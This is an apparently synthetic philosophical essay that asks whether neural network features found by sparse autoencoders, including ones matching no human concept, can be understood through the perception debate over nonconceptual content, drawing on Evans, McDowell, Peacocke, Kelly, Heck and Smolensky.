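# Nonconceptual content and neural network features that match no human concept

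## Features, labels and concepts: what the question is

Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if the creature or system in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify it. In the standard example, someone sees that two paint chips differ slightly in shade but has only one concept, red, for both. Philosophers have argued over the idea since Gareth Evans introduced it in 1982 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, 2003).

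A problem that looks similar has come up in the study of artificial neural networks. Researchers who examine these networks find internal variables, called features, that respond to some inputs and not to others. Many features match familiar concepts, such as dogs or the colour blue. Others may respond just as reliably but match no concept that people now have. These are called unmatched features here. They differ from nonconceptual content in perception in whose concepts are missing, and whether the arguments about perception also apply to them depends on that difference.

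### What a feature is

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. If the list has d entries, each input corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A feature may be a single entry in the list (a neuron) or a direction in the space, whose value is how far the activations extend along it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also includes positions on a curved surface. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" has also meant an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. Researchers can intervene on all of these by changing their values on purpose and measuring what changes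 later in the network.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, which makes them harder to study as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, and they demonstrated it in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. If large networks do the same, their features are directions that involve many neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this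 is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They run the original network on a large body of inputs and record the activations x at one layer. An encoder turns each x into a much longer list f:

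f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this quantity small, on average over the recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second adds up the entries of f, which penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished list usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, with fewer than 1% above zero for any one input. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space.

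That formula has no term for meaning or for people, so training favours any entry that helps rebuild the activations while keeping few entries active, whether or not anyone could say what the entry responds to. Training also doesn't guarantee that the original network uses the entry as a unit. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of entries that divide a single topic, such as mathematical terms, along an arbitrary line. An entry that nobody can label may therefore mark a distinction for which people have no concept, or it may be an artefact of the method.

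Whether a network has features that match no human concept is an open question only if "feature" is defined without requiring such a match. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, which rules out unmatched features, although the same survey allows that a network's concepts may have no natural human description. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable properties of the input but decided against it, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody at first understands. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also defines features as independent components of the model, whether or not they align with human concepts.

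### How features get their labels

The autoencoder produces numbers and directions but doesn't name the features. A labeller, either a person or a language model, names a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. If a feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". If it fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label is presumably "misspellings". Both examples come from Kim and colleagues, who note that people usually manage to inspect about a hundred features this way.

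Researchers use language models to label the other tens of thousands of features. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, most of them poor by OpenAI's own scoring. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical recent method. One language model sees up to ten of the text excerpts that activate the feature most strongly, together with five from each quartile of its non-zero activations, and writes a description. A second model sees only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts where the feature activates. Up to 50 of the new excerpts activate the feature, and 50 random ones do not. In a harder version of the test, the excerpts that do not activate the feature activate a different one with a similar direction.

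Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label a feature without using the excerpts. They insert the feature's direction into a language model that they have trained to put such directions into words. The label then comes from different evidence, but the vocabulary is no larger because the output is still ordinary language.

Kim and colleagues stress that there is no answer key for checking these labels, so it helps to be strict about what a label means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that fall under the named concept. A neuron can come close to meeting one half of that claim while falling far short of the other, for example by activating on nearly all of those inputs but also on many others.

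Suppose that a network which processes light has a feature that fires only for wavelengths from 583 to 586 nanometres. A labeller looks at the strongest firings, finds yellow light every time and labels the feature "yellow", a word that in this example covers 570 to 590 nanometres. The label is true of every firing, because the feature fires only for yellow light. But the feature's band is 3 nanometres wide and the label's is 20, so if the inputs are evenly spread across wavelengths, the feature does not fire for 17/20, or 85%, of the yellow inputs.

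A careless test would not show that the label "yellow" is too broad for this feature. Such a test might use 50 wavelengths at which the feature fires and 50 at which it is silent, with the silent ones drawn evenly from the rest of a visible range of 400 to 700 nanometres. Only 17 of those 297 silent nanometres are yellow, so someone who predicts a firing whenever the light is yellow will get all 50 firings and about 47 of the 50 silences right, and the label will look excellent. If the silent cases instead come from the range of a neighbouring feature that fires between 586 and 589 nanometres, every case in the test is yellow and the label does no better than chance. Collecting the strongest firings would not reveal the problem either, because they include no silent cases.

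A label can therefore be useful without naming the distinction the feature tracks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out more generally that being able to describe a feature does not show that it corresponds to a concept people use in their own reasoning. So the features that match no human concept may include some with plausible labels, as well as some with none.

### What a feature represents

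Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, as when they write that weights connect features, and for something in the input that a neuron detects, such as a dog's snout. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds both uses within single well-known papers and recommends a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle, the internal state that represents something, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, for example, the lines are a vehicle and the territory is their content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges the field to adopt the same distinction. If "feature" refers to something inside the network, then a feature is a vehicle, and whether it represents anything, and what, are separate questions.

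A state with content has correctness conditions, and its content determines what they are. The belief that the car is in the driveway is correct if the car is there and mistaken if it is not, and a perception is accurate or inaccurate in a similar way. Suppose that noise in the network makes the invented feature fire at 575 nanometres. The firing is correct if the feature's content is yellow, since light of 575 nanometres is yellow, but it is an error if the content is the narrower band. If the feature instead stays silent at 575 nanometres, it has failed to detect yellow on the first reading and has responded correctly on the second.

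So listing the inputs that activate a feature does not yet tell us its content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns of the same confusion with human concepts, where "picking out" may mean either what a concept refers to or what a person sorts under it. People who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles are still thinking about arthritis, but their false belief will lead them to sort some cases wrongly.

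A theory of content explains what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs, or cats rather than cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list where one might look for this in a network: the feature's relation to inputs, to the network's outputs, to the examples it trained on, and to other internal states. The list doesn't include a labeller's vocabulary, but some theories may still make content depend on it, and much of the dispute about unmatched features concerns whether they should.

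### What it takes to have a concept

Concepts are constituents of thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Barez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, and in that sense almost any well-behaved feature matches a concept. The philosophical sense is narrower but has no settled definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) records a long dispute over whether concepts are symbols in the mind, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Another question matters more for nonconceptual content: what must a creature be able to do to count as having a concept? *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007) found no consensus on this.

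By the least demanding standard, sorting, a creature has the concept of a tree if it can tell trees from other things or act towards them in a suitable way. One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking.

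Free recombination is a stricter requirement, which Evans called the generality constraint. An ability that works in only one setting does not meet it. Someone who can think that this apple is red must be able to use the same idea of the apple to think that it is heavy, and the same idea of redness to think that a door is red.

A still stricter standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to John McDowell, says that a thinker has a concept only if they can give reasons for certain central judgements that use it. If giving reasons takes language, animals and infants have no concepts by this standard. Critics answer that it may be enough to make judgements that are in fact justified, or that a creature could identify its reasons without communicating them.

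The same mental state can have conceptual content by one standard and nonconceptual content by another. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants grew used to a screen rotating through 180 degrees, then reacted when it seemed to pass through an object behind it. They appear to represent the hidden object as solid and still there. By the sorting standard, this may be enough for a concept of an object, which would make the content conceptual. By the recombination standard, the content is nonconceptual if the ability belongs to a special-purpose system for tracking objects and isn't available for general thought. By the reason-giving standard, it is nonconceptual either way.

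Whether the invented colour feature is nonconceptual also depends on what having a concept requires. If sorting is enough, a network that sorts light at 583 and 586 nanometres and acts on the result has a concept of that band, and nothing in its state is nonconceptual. If recombination is necessary, the answer depends on whether the network can combine this distinction with its others, which researchers would have to test. The reason-giving standard, if it requires reasons in words, is the hardest for unmatched features to meet. A language model uses human languages, which have no word for such a feature, so it would need a description to state its reason. For many unmatched features, nobody may have one.

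### Whose concept is missing

In the debate over perception, the theorist has a concept that the perceiver lacks. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, early stages of visual processing represent zero-crossings, the points where the values in a filtered image change sign, which tend to mark edges. Ordinary perceivers have never heard of zero-crossings, but Marr had the concept and could use it to write down what the states represent. Linguists similarly credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, which the linguists formulate in terms that most speakers do not know. Even in the argument from fine shades of colour, the philosopher writes "red27" for a shade that the perceiver sees but has no concept for.

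The dispute in these cases is over what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, the rule that a specification of someone's thought should use only concepts that person has. Defenders of nonconceptual content drop the rule for perception and for processes below the level of the person. They hold that a specification can be right even if whoever is in the state could not have given it. They do not usually have to consider a state that nobody can specify.

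When a feature matches no human concept, the labeller lacks the concept, but the network may or may not have it, depending on the standard for having a concept. The older arguments therefore do not transfer as they stand. If they succeed, perceivers can represent shades for which they have no concepts, so content does not depend on the concepts of whoever has the representation. Showing that a state can have a definite content that no possible labeller could specify would take a separate argument. Further premises are also needed to conclude that a feature represents nothing from the fact that no labeller can say what it represents.

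The two gaps also vary independently. A labeller who knows colour words but no physics can do little better than call the invented feature "yellow", while a physicist can label it "light of 583 to 586 nanometres". The network is the same in both cases, so it would be odd if the feature's content became more precise because the labeller knew more physics. Anyone who thinks that content depends on the labeller has to explain why this isn't odd.

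Using a language model to label features does not remove the labeller's gap, because the model may encode more physics than most people know but still writes its labels in words that people already use.

### Three ways for a concept to be missing

"No concept fits this feature" can mean three things, the mildest being that no single word names it. People have concepts they can express only with a phrase, such as nocturnal animals that live in trees, or things to sell at a garage sale. The invented feature is of this kind for a labeller who knows about wavelengths. This raises no philosophical problem, since a label can be a phrase, but a labelling method that allows only two or three words will produce failures that seem more significant than they are.

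A more serious case is a distinction for which people have no compact concept yet. Someone might list ten thousand inputs that activate a feature, or write a formula that predicts its firing, without anyone being able to think with the distinction. Elhage and colleagues' imagined discovery by AlphaFold is initially such a case. OpenAI raised the same possibility, suggesting that some neurons might represent single concepts that people "don't understand or have words for". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates concepts that people already understand from those they could understand with the right explanation, and expresses optimism that the second group includes whatever a network has learned. That optimism depends heavily on the proviso "given enough time and memory". A person could check an explanation with a million clauses line by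 line without gaining a new concept.

Finally, there may be concepts that people could not grasp at all. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds nothing incoherent in this idea. He identifies a concept by what it would take to possess it, and human beings may be too limited ever to meet some of those conditions. Philosophers who take concepts to be mental symbols can also accept the idea, because there are types of symbol that will never occur in anyone's mind. This does not establish that any network feature is such a concept, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* leaves open whether people could in principle understand the non-human concepts that networks seem to learn.

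It is hard to tell whether people don't yet have a concept for a feature or could never acquire one, because repeated failures to label the feature are consistent with both. Success is more informative, because if even one person learns to think with the distinction the feature tracks, people can grasp it.

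## The debate over perception: can experience represent more than we have concepts for?

Evans opened this debate in *The Varieties of Reference* by asking whether people have a colour concept for every shade they can tell apart. They seem to have far fewer. If so, a person's concepts do not limit what their experience can represent. Philosophers who accept this are called nonconceptualists. Their opponents, the conceptualists, include John McDowell and Bill Brewer. Chuard (2006), in *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification*, states the conceptualist view strictly as the claim that nobody can experience an object, property or relation without having a concept of it and using that concept in the experience.

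Peacocke (2001) writes in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* that everyone in the debate accepts that experience represents the world in fine detail. The two sides disagree about whether concepts can supply that detail.

### The conceptual constraint and how to lift it

Conceptualists apply the conceptual constraint to perception as well as belief, so that only the perceiver's own concepts can specify what an experience represents. The rule is plausible for belief. Particle physics might correctly describe what makes it true that a car is in the driveway, but it would be a bad description of what the car's owner believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rule to the ideas that a description of what people believe or perceive must be faithful to how they apprehend the world, and that how they apprehend it depends on the concepts they have.

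Nonconceptualists usually keep the first idea and reject the second. For them, "red27" describes an experience better than "red" does, because it is more faithful to how the paint chip looks.

Robert Stalnaker drops the rule for belief as well. He takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be if the belief were true. Few believers understand the theory of possible worlds, so on his view all content is nonconceptual. The drawback is that "nonconceptual" no longer distinguishes the content of perception from the content of belief.

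### Three arguments for nonconceptual content

Evans's remark about shades became the argument from fineness of grain, which Abath (2005) sets out in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities*. To have a concept for everything we experience, we would have to be able to recognize everything we experience. But we experience very specific shades that we cannot recognize, so we lack concepts for them. In Abath's example, someone looking at a row of black books can see that one is darker than the next and can recognize them all as black, without recognizing any of the shades as one they have seen before.

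Even if this argument fails for some people, nonconceptualism could still be true. A paint specialist might learn a concept for every shade on a chart, but the chart presumably looked much the same before the training. If so, the specialist didn't need those concepts to see the shades.

Another argument concerns learning. Peacocke imagines someone acquiring the concept of a pyramid by looking at examples. The learner's experience must give sufficient reason to apply the concept, because people apply this concept by looking. But the experience cannot already include the concept, or the learner would have nothing to learn. Peacocke concludes that people can see something as pyramid-shaped before they have the concept of a pyramid. In *Enzo and Me*, Roskies (2004) argues that if experience contained only concepts that people already had, they could not get new ones from it, and their concepts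 would have to be innate. Roskies finds that biologically and psychologically implausible.

Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, points to a possible reply, which is that having the experience might be enough to give someone the concept. The experience would then explain why the person has the concept, even though they never had the experience without it. This is easy to believe of a striking new colour but harder to believe of pyramids, because a learner may need several examples before they can tell pyramids from other solids.

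Peacocke has come to see a third argument, about infants and animals, as the most important. A cat and an adult human can both see a surface as at a certain distance and direction. If the cat has no concepts and the two perceptions share this content, some of the human's perceptual content is nonconceptual too. McDowell accepts that animals perceive their surroundings and are not automata, but denies that they have experiences in the same sense as adult humans.

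Speaks thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "nonconceptual". If the word means a different kind of content from the content of beliefs, the cat's lack of concepts does not show that its perceptions have that kind of content. If it means content for which the perceiver lacks concepts, the cat's perception qualifies, but the human might have concepts for exactly the same content. Speaks is right that the conclusion does not follow. Still, conceptualists who grant that the content is the same must explain why humans need concepts to enter a state that cats can enter without them.

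Another way to resist the case for nonconceptual content is to credit animals with concepts. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne argues that all perception involves belief, and therefore concepts, even in lizards and bees. Byrne also holds that a believer can have a concept that no English expression matches, so the lack of a human word for what a creature represents is no evidence that the creature lacks the concept.

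### States below the level of the person

The nearest precedents for network features are what philosophers call subpersonal states, rather than conscious experiences. Cognitive scientists attribute subpersonal states, such as the zero-crossings in Marr's theory of vision or a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar, to systems within the person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these states as nonconceptual because they are insulated from a person's beliefs and desires, not because they are unconscious. People who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun still need concepts of the Earth and the Sun when they aren't thinking about it. This belief can combine with their other beliefs to support new conclusions. By contrast, a representation of a zero-crossing passes to the next stage of visual processing and operates independently of what the person believes or wants. Similarly,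 speakers use the rules of grammar to understand sentences but cannot reason from them.

Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in treating visual illusions as evidence that some visual content is insulated from a person's other knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Müller and Athanassios Raftopoulos proposed that this insulation is both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content.

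Conscious perception probably doesn't require concepts for what it represents, though concepts can help cause an experience. In one experiment, people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey to them. They made it slightly blue, because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish. Their knowledge of bananas had changed what they saw. But Fiona Macpherson argues that someone with no concept of a banana or of yellow could have the same type of experience.

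This matters for network features because many of them may not be insulated. Later layers of a language model can use the same feature in many different computations, and researchers can intervene on the feature to find out which computations use it. A feature that serves a single narrow computation is much like a zero-crossing, but one that later layers combine freely with other features is a better candidate for a concept the network has, whether or not people share it.

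Evans's original notion was also closer to these states than the one in most of the later debate. He seems to have thought that perceptual information is unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. Conceptualists about experience can also accept subpersonal content. Heck notes in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* that they are concerned with conscious states that can serve as reasons for belief. McDowell regards subpersonal content as merely "as if" content, but conceptualism about experience doesn't require this view.

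### Why perception might have to be conceptual

Conceptualists' positive argument concerns how experience gives us reasons for belief. When someone believes that a cup is yellow because it looks yellow, the cup's look gives them a reason for the belief as well as causing it. On the simplest account of how this works, which Heck describes, a person who sees that the cup is yellow stands in a certain relation to the proposition that it is yellow, and forms the belief by importing that same proposition into thought, without any inference. If perception had a different kind of content from belief, there would be nothing to import, and it would be unclear how an experience could count for or against a belief.

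McDowell adds that rational thinkers can examine their reasons by asking whether an experience supports a belief, and doubts that they could compare the two unless both had conceptual content. Brewer similarly says that people must be able to recognize their reasons as reasons. If an experience had nonconceptual content, Brewer thinks, they could do this only indirectly, by noticing that they were in a mental state of a certain type, recalling that states of that type are a reason to believe something, and inferring that they had such a reason. People don't go through these steps when they glance at a cup.

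*Perception and conceptual content* (2013) describes McDowell's argument as moving from an apparent platitude, that experiences justify beliefs, to the controversial claim that experiences have conceptual content. The argument depends on the premise that only conceptual contents can stand in rational relations, which nonconceptualists deny. Peacocke agrees that Brewer's roundabout inference would be unacceptable but offers an alternative. A person can ask, "Is its looking that way a reason to think it's square?" The phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a way of looking, which need not be a concept. A person can therefore examine an experience in thought even if the experience isn't made up of concepts.

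Peacocke also explains why the step from experience to belief is rational. The same figure can look like a square or like a regular diamond. It looks like a square when the perceiver sees it as symmetrical about lines through the midpoints of its sides, and like a diamond when they see it as symmetrical about lines through its corners. Part of having the concept of a square is being ready to apply it when something looks symmetrical in the first way. The perceiver doesn't need a concept of symmetry or any belief about their own mental state to do this.

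Heck agrees that perceptions and beliefs can be rationally related even if their contents differ in kind, but is wary of saying that an experience can support a belief only when the subject thinks about the experience. In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) concedes that some versions of Evans's idea are open to McDowell's objection and argues that one is not. *Perceptual reasons* suggests that opponents of conceptualism could accept Brewer's premises without accepting conceptualism. The argument from justification therefore requires nonconceptualists to explain how experience can justify belief, and they have at least one workable explanation.

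### "That shade"

McDowell replies to Evans that people have more colour concepts than their colour words suggest. Someone looking at a paint chip can think of its colour as "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, which picks out the shade by pointing, so it is as precise as the experience. People don't need a stock of such concepts in advance. In a passage Abath quotes, McDowell says that we have "whichever we need, exactly when we need them".

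But having a concept of a shade takes more than gesturing at it. McDowell compares a mere gesture to Wittgenstein's example of a man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on his head to prove it. McDowell therefore requires that the person still be able to think of the shade, if only briefly, after seeing it, so that they could judge whether a later sample matched. Brewer similarly requires that the concept remain usable for a while without the sample.

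Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, calls this the re-identification condition and uses it to argue against them. To have a demonstrative concept of something, a person must be able to identify it again with reasonable consistency. Kelly supports the condition by imagining someone who can always tell a triangle from a square when both are in view. An examiner then shows the triangle alone ten times and asks whether it is the shape that was on the left. The person says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that this person lacks the concept that "that shape" would express.

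The next case uses two similar greens instead of the shapes. The subject always sees that the chips differ when they are side by side, but with one chip alone the answers are again split evenly. The same thing can happen in ordinary life, since people who have chosen one of two paint chips and then dropped both may struggle to say which one they preferred. The subject's experiences of the two greens differ, yet by the re-identification condition the subject has no demonstrative concept of either. By McDowell's own standard, then, the subject's experience represents something the subject has no concept for.

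Conceptualists could deny that such a person is possible, but nothing about seeing a colour seems to guarantee any particular memory of it. Kelly needs only the possibility, because McDowell and Brewer claim that experience must be conceptual. Another reply is harder for Kelly to answer. It says that the subject has a single experience, whose content is that there is "that difference" between the chips. Schmidt, in *Conceptualism Can't Account for the Phenomenology of Hallucination*, objects to a similar idea about comparative concepts such as "darker", on the grounds that a comparison cannot give the content of seeing one chip on its own.

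Diana Raffman's 1995 work suggests that Kelly's subject may be quite ordinary. Raffman argued that people recognize colours by matching them to structures in memory that are much coarser than the differences people can see. Storing every shade would overload memory for little benefit. Abath replies that Raffman's explanation concerns long-term memory, whereas the ability McDowell's account requires may last only moments. Abath adds that there is some evidence for such short-lived abilities.

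Abath is right about Raffman's explanation, but this does not settle the matter in McDowell's favour. Jérôme Dokic and Elisabeth Pacherie point out that McDowell would be refuted if people could barely tell two shades apart side by side but could not do so reliably when they saw one shortly after the other. Even if short-term memory were as fine-grained as perception, this would show only that people happen to have a concept for every shade they see. Peacocke argues that people could lack the memory mechanisms and still have the same experience, and that matching tests with both samples in view would still reveal the detail of that experience.

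The better defence of demonstrative concepts gives up the re-identification condition, as Speaks and Chuard both do. Speaks imagines Kelly's subject pointing at the single chip and saying, "I'm not sure whether that colour is the same as the one on the left earlier." The subject seems to understand this sentence, and could hardly take the test without understanding the examiner's question about that colour. So the subject can think about the colour without being able to identify it later.

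This seems correct, though it removes McDowell's reason for calling "that shade" a concept. Kelly mentions a possible substitute. While the chip is in view, a person can think that its colour is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a red Burgundy, which appears to satisfy Evans's requirement that concepts recombine. Recombination might then replace recognition as the reason for counting "that shade" as a concept, and a concept could last exactly as long as the experience.

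### Which comes first, the seeing or the pointing?

Heck's priority argument applies even if perceivers have a demonstrative concept for every shade. People can think "that shade" because they see the shade. If the experience explains why they have the concept, the concept cannot give the experience its content.

Brewer answers that to experience a colour sample just is to entertain a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither comes first or causes the other. Speaks's reply to the argument from learning is similar. The answer is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to think that having the experience and entertaining the content are the same. Roskies gives a reason to think that they are different. To form a new demonstrative concept, a person has to attend to something, and experience must already contain the thing that attention selects.

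Hallucination adds to the difficulty. Schmidt accepts that attention and tracking can determine which property a bare demonstrative picks out, for example a dress's shade and not its shape. But someone who hallucinates a teal dress in a pitch-dark room has no teal there to attend to. A conceptualist can say that the demonstrative refers to the shade it would track in normal conditions. Schmidt replies that a property that nothing in the room has would then explain how the experience feels, and a property is not a concept. Schmidt also notes that in 2006 Brewer gave up the view that experience has representational content.

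### Different states or different contents?

"Nonconceptual" can describe a state or its content, and much of the debate has conflated the two. State nonconceptualism is the view that people can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. It allows that a perception and a belief could have the same content, even though only the belief requires having those concepts. Content nonconceptualism is the stronger view that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

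Heck drew this distinction in 2000, and Byrne, Speaks and others have since argued that the usual arguments support only the weaker view. If someone sees red27 without having a concept of it, this shows that the experience does not require the concept, but leaves open whether the content of the experience is a proposition, a set of possible worlds or something else. The amount of detail in experience does not support the stronger view either. Heck remarked that a thousand words would hardly begin to describe how the world looks at a given moment, and Speaks answers that this shows only that perception contains more information than a thought does.

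José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the weaker view can stand alone. If perceptions and beliefs have the same kind of content, we need to explain why only beliefs require concepts. One might answer that perception and belief play different roles in the mind, but then we need to explain why only one of those roles requires concepts. A difference in content would explain it. Josefa Toribio argues more directly that a specification of content must be faithful to how a creature apprehends the world, which depends on what the creature can do. A creature with no conceptual abilities therefore cannot have conceptual contents. Her argument relies on the first of the two ideas behind the conceptual constraint, so it should not persuade someone who, like Stalnaker, rejects that idea.

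In later work, Heck explains what a difference in content would be. Beliefs have conceptual content if the ability to think that a is F is made up of two separate abilities, one to think of a and one to think of things as F, and these explain why the thinker can also form other thoughts. Having thoughts in the right pattern isn't enough, because a creature could in principle have a separate, unrelated ability for each thought, although Heck thinks such a creature is implausible.

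The mental maps people use to find their way do not have this structure. Heck points out that no map is the negation of another, and no map represents that one of two maps is right. Moving one landmark on a map changes its relation to many others at once. There is also no single correct way to write out everything a map shows as a list of sentences, because the map has no parts that correspond to the sentences.

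Heck suspects that vision is similar. In a ten-by-ten grid of blue patches, the top left and bottom right patches might be the same shade and look the same shade, yet a viewer may be unable to say whether they match. But someone who believes that their laptop is grey and that their car is grey can easily tell that they believe the same thing about both. Heck presents these claims about vision as empirical conjectures. In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, Toribio defends the general approach of inferring what kind of content a representation has from its structure.

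### Can there be content without any concepts?

Most examples in the debate involve people who have many concepts and lack a few. The autonomy thesis is the claim that even a creature with no concepts could have states with nonconceptual content. Peacocke named the thesis and in 1992 argued against it. Peacocke reasoned that to represent places in an objective world, a creature must be able to identify a place again and build an integrated picture of its surroundings. To do this, it must keep track of its own changing position, which requires at least a rudimentary concept of itself.

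Bermúdez replied in 1994 that a creature could keep track of its position without a concept of itself. Peacocke resisted at first but accepted the autonomy thesis in 2002. He changed his mind only about the last step of the argument. He still thought that a creature needs substantial abilities to have spatial content, such as using its perceptions to build a map and find its way back to places.

Peacocke's 2001 paper also distinguishes having content about an objective world from conceiving of the world as objective. Suppose a creature can judge whether three objects are in a straight line only by looking and by using its mental map. Its perception can still be correct or mistaken about the line. A child who lays a ruler against the objects also grasps that the same fact can show up in other ways, with no fixed limit on what those ways are. Peacocke holds that conceptual thought requires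 this open-endedness but perception does not.

### What carries over to a neural network

The argument from fineness of grain starts from how colours look to someone. Both sides agree that an experience of red27 represents a specific shade, but they disagree about whether concepts are involved. The invented feature that fires only between 583 and 586 nanometres discriminates those wavelengths from others, but whether it represents anything is part of the question. *Content, illusion, partition* (2001) restricts nonconceptual content to mental states that represent something for a subject, which excludes the states of refrigerators and messy rooms. Applying the argument to a network therefore requires a further premise, either that the network is a subject or that states can have content without representing anything for a subject.

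Subpersonal states such as zero-crossings don't establish the second premise, because they are stages in the vision of a creature that sees, and a network feature may not contribute to anyone's perception. Defenders of content in features therefore need something like the autonomy thesis, and Peacocke's example suggests that they also need to say what the network must be able to do with the feature.

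The argument from justification does not transfer easily to networks either, because it depends on a thinker's experiences being reasons for beliefs. Unless a network has beliefs for which its features provide reasons, the argument gives no ground for saying that the features must have conceptual content, or that features matching no human concept have no content. The argument from learning gives no more support to the claim that networks have nonconceptual content. A human learner has to see what the examples have in common to acquire a concept, but training adjusts a network's weights whether or not the network understands anything, so we can explain how a feature arose without assuming earlier content.

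Kelly's gap between discrimination and memory does not arise in the same way in a trained network, because a feature normally responds the same way whenever the network receives the same input. In one sense, then, the feature re-identifies its shade every time. If a feature falls short of being a concept, this is more likely because the network cannot combine it with other features. Heck's distinction between kinds of content is useful here because it depends on structure and does not assume that the network is conscious. Researchers could test whether a network that represents a as F and b as G can also represent a as G, and then intervene to see whether the same internal parts are responsible in each case.

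A labeller who points to a feature's strongest examples and says "that property" may still lack a demonstrative concept of the property. McDowell distinguishes someone who has the colour of a rose in mind from someone who can think of it only as "the shade of the rose I saw that day". Peacocke makes a related point about a person who points at a wall behind them and says "that shade" without looking. The words refer to a shade, but the speaker has no perceptual concept of it. A labeller who can see what the examples share may have a demonstrative concept of it, but one who cannot is like the person pointing without looking, and by "that property" means only "whatever this feature responds to".

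## The case that networks represent distinctions no human concept matches

Researchers expected neural networks to contain features finer than ordinary concepts long before they had tools to find them. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) described what such features might be in connectionist models, the forerunners of today's networks.

### Units below the level of concepts

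Most models of the mind at that time were programs that manipulated symbols, each with roughly the meaning of a word. Smolensky thought connectionist models could not work this way. A unit in such a model does something very simple, such as adding up its weighted inputs and transforming the sum. If each unit also meant something as simple as a word, the network would be just a web of associations. That might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.

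Smolensky proposed that a familiar concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He called the level of individual units "subconceptual". On his view, a complete, formal and precise description of the system is generally manageable only at that level, and descriptions in ordinary concepts are incomplete, informal or approximate.

Smolensky formulated these hypotheses without arguing that they were true. By "subconceptual" he meant only that the units fall below the concepts people consciously use for the task. One of his examples is a model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned the past tense of English verbs. People describe that task with words like "go" and "went", whereas the model used features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few speakers have this concept, but phoneticians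 do, and Rumelhart and McClelland took their features from existing theory. As with Marr's zero-crossings, a theorist can specify these features even though the perceiver can't.

Hidden units, which lie between a network's input and output, come closer to being features that match no human concept, because nobody decides in advance what they should represent. Smolensky hoped that analysing them would reveal general principles of subconceptual representation, assuming that theorists could state what they found.

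Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, connected these networks to nonconceptual content. Classical cognitive science explained psychological phenomena by how concepts relate to each other and to whatever senses or acts on the world. Cussins thought this was the wrong kind of explanation for networks like Smolensky's, and wanted to explain how a system could come to have concepts at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cussins specified nonconceptual content by abilities and thought connectionist networks were a natural match for it below the level of the person. For example, a theorist might specify where someone sees a cup by their ability to reach for it, rather than by coordinates the person may not understand.

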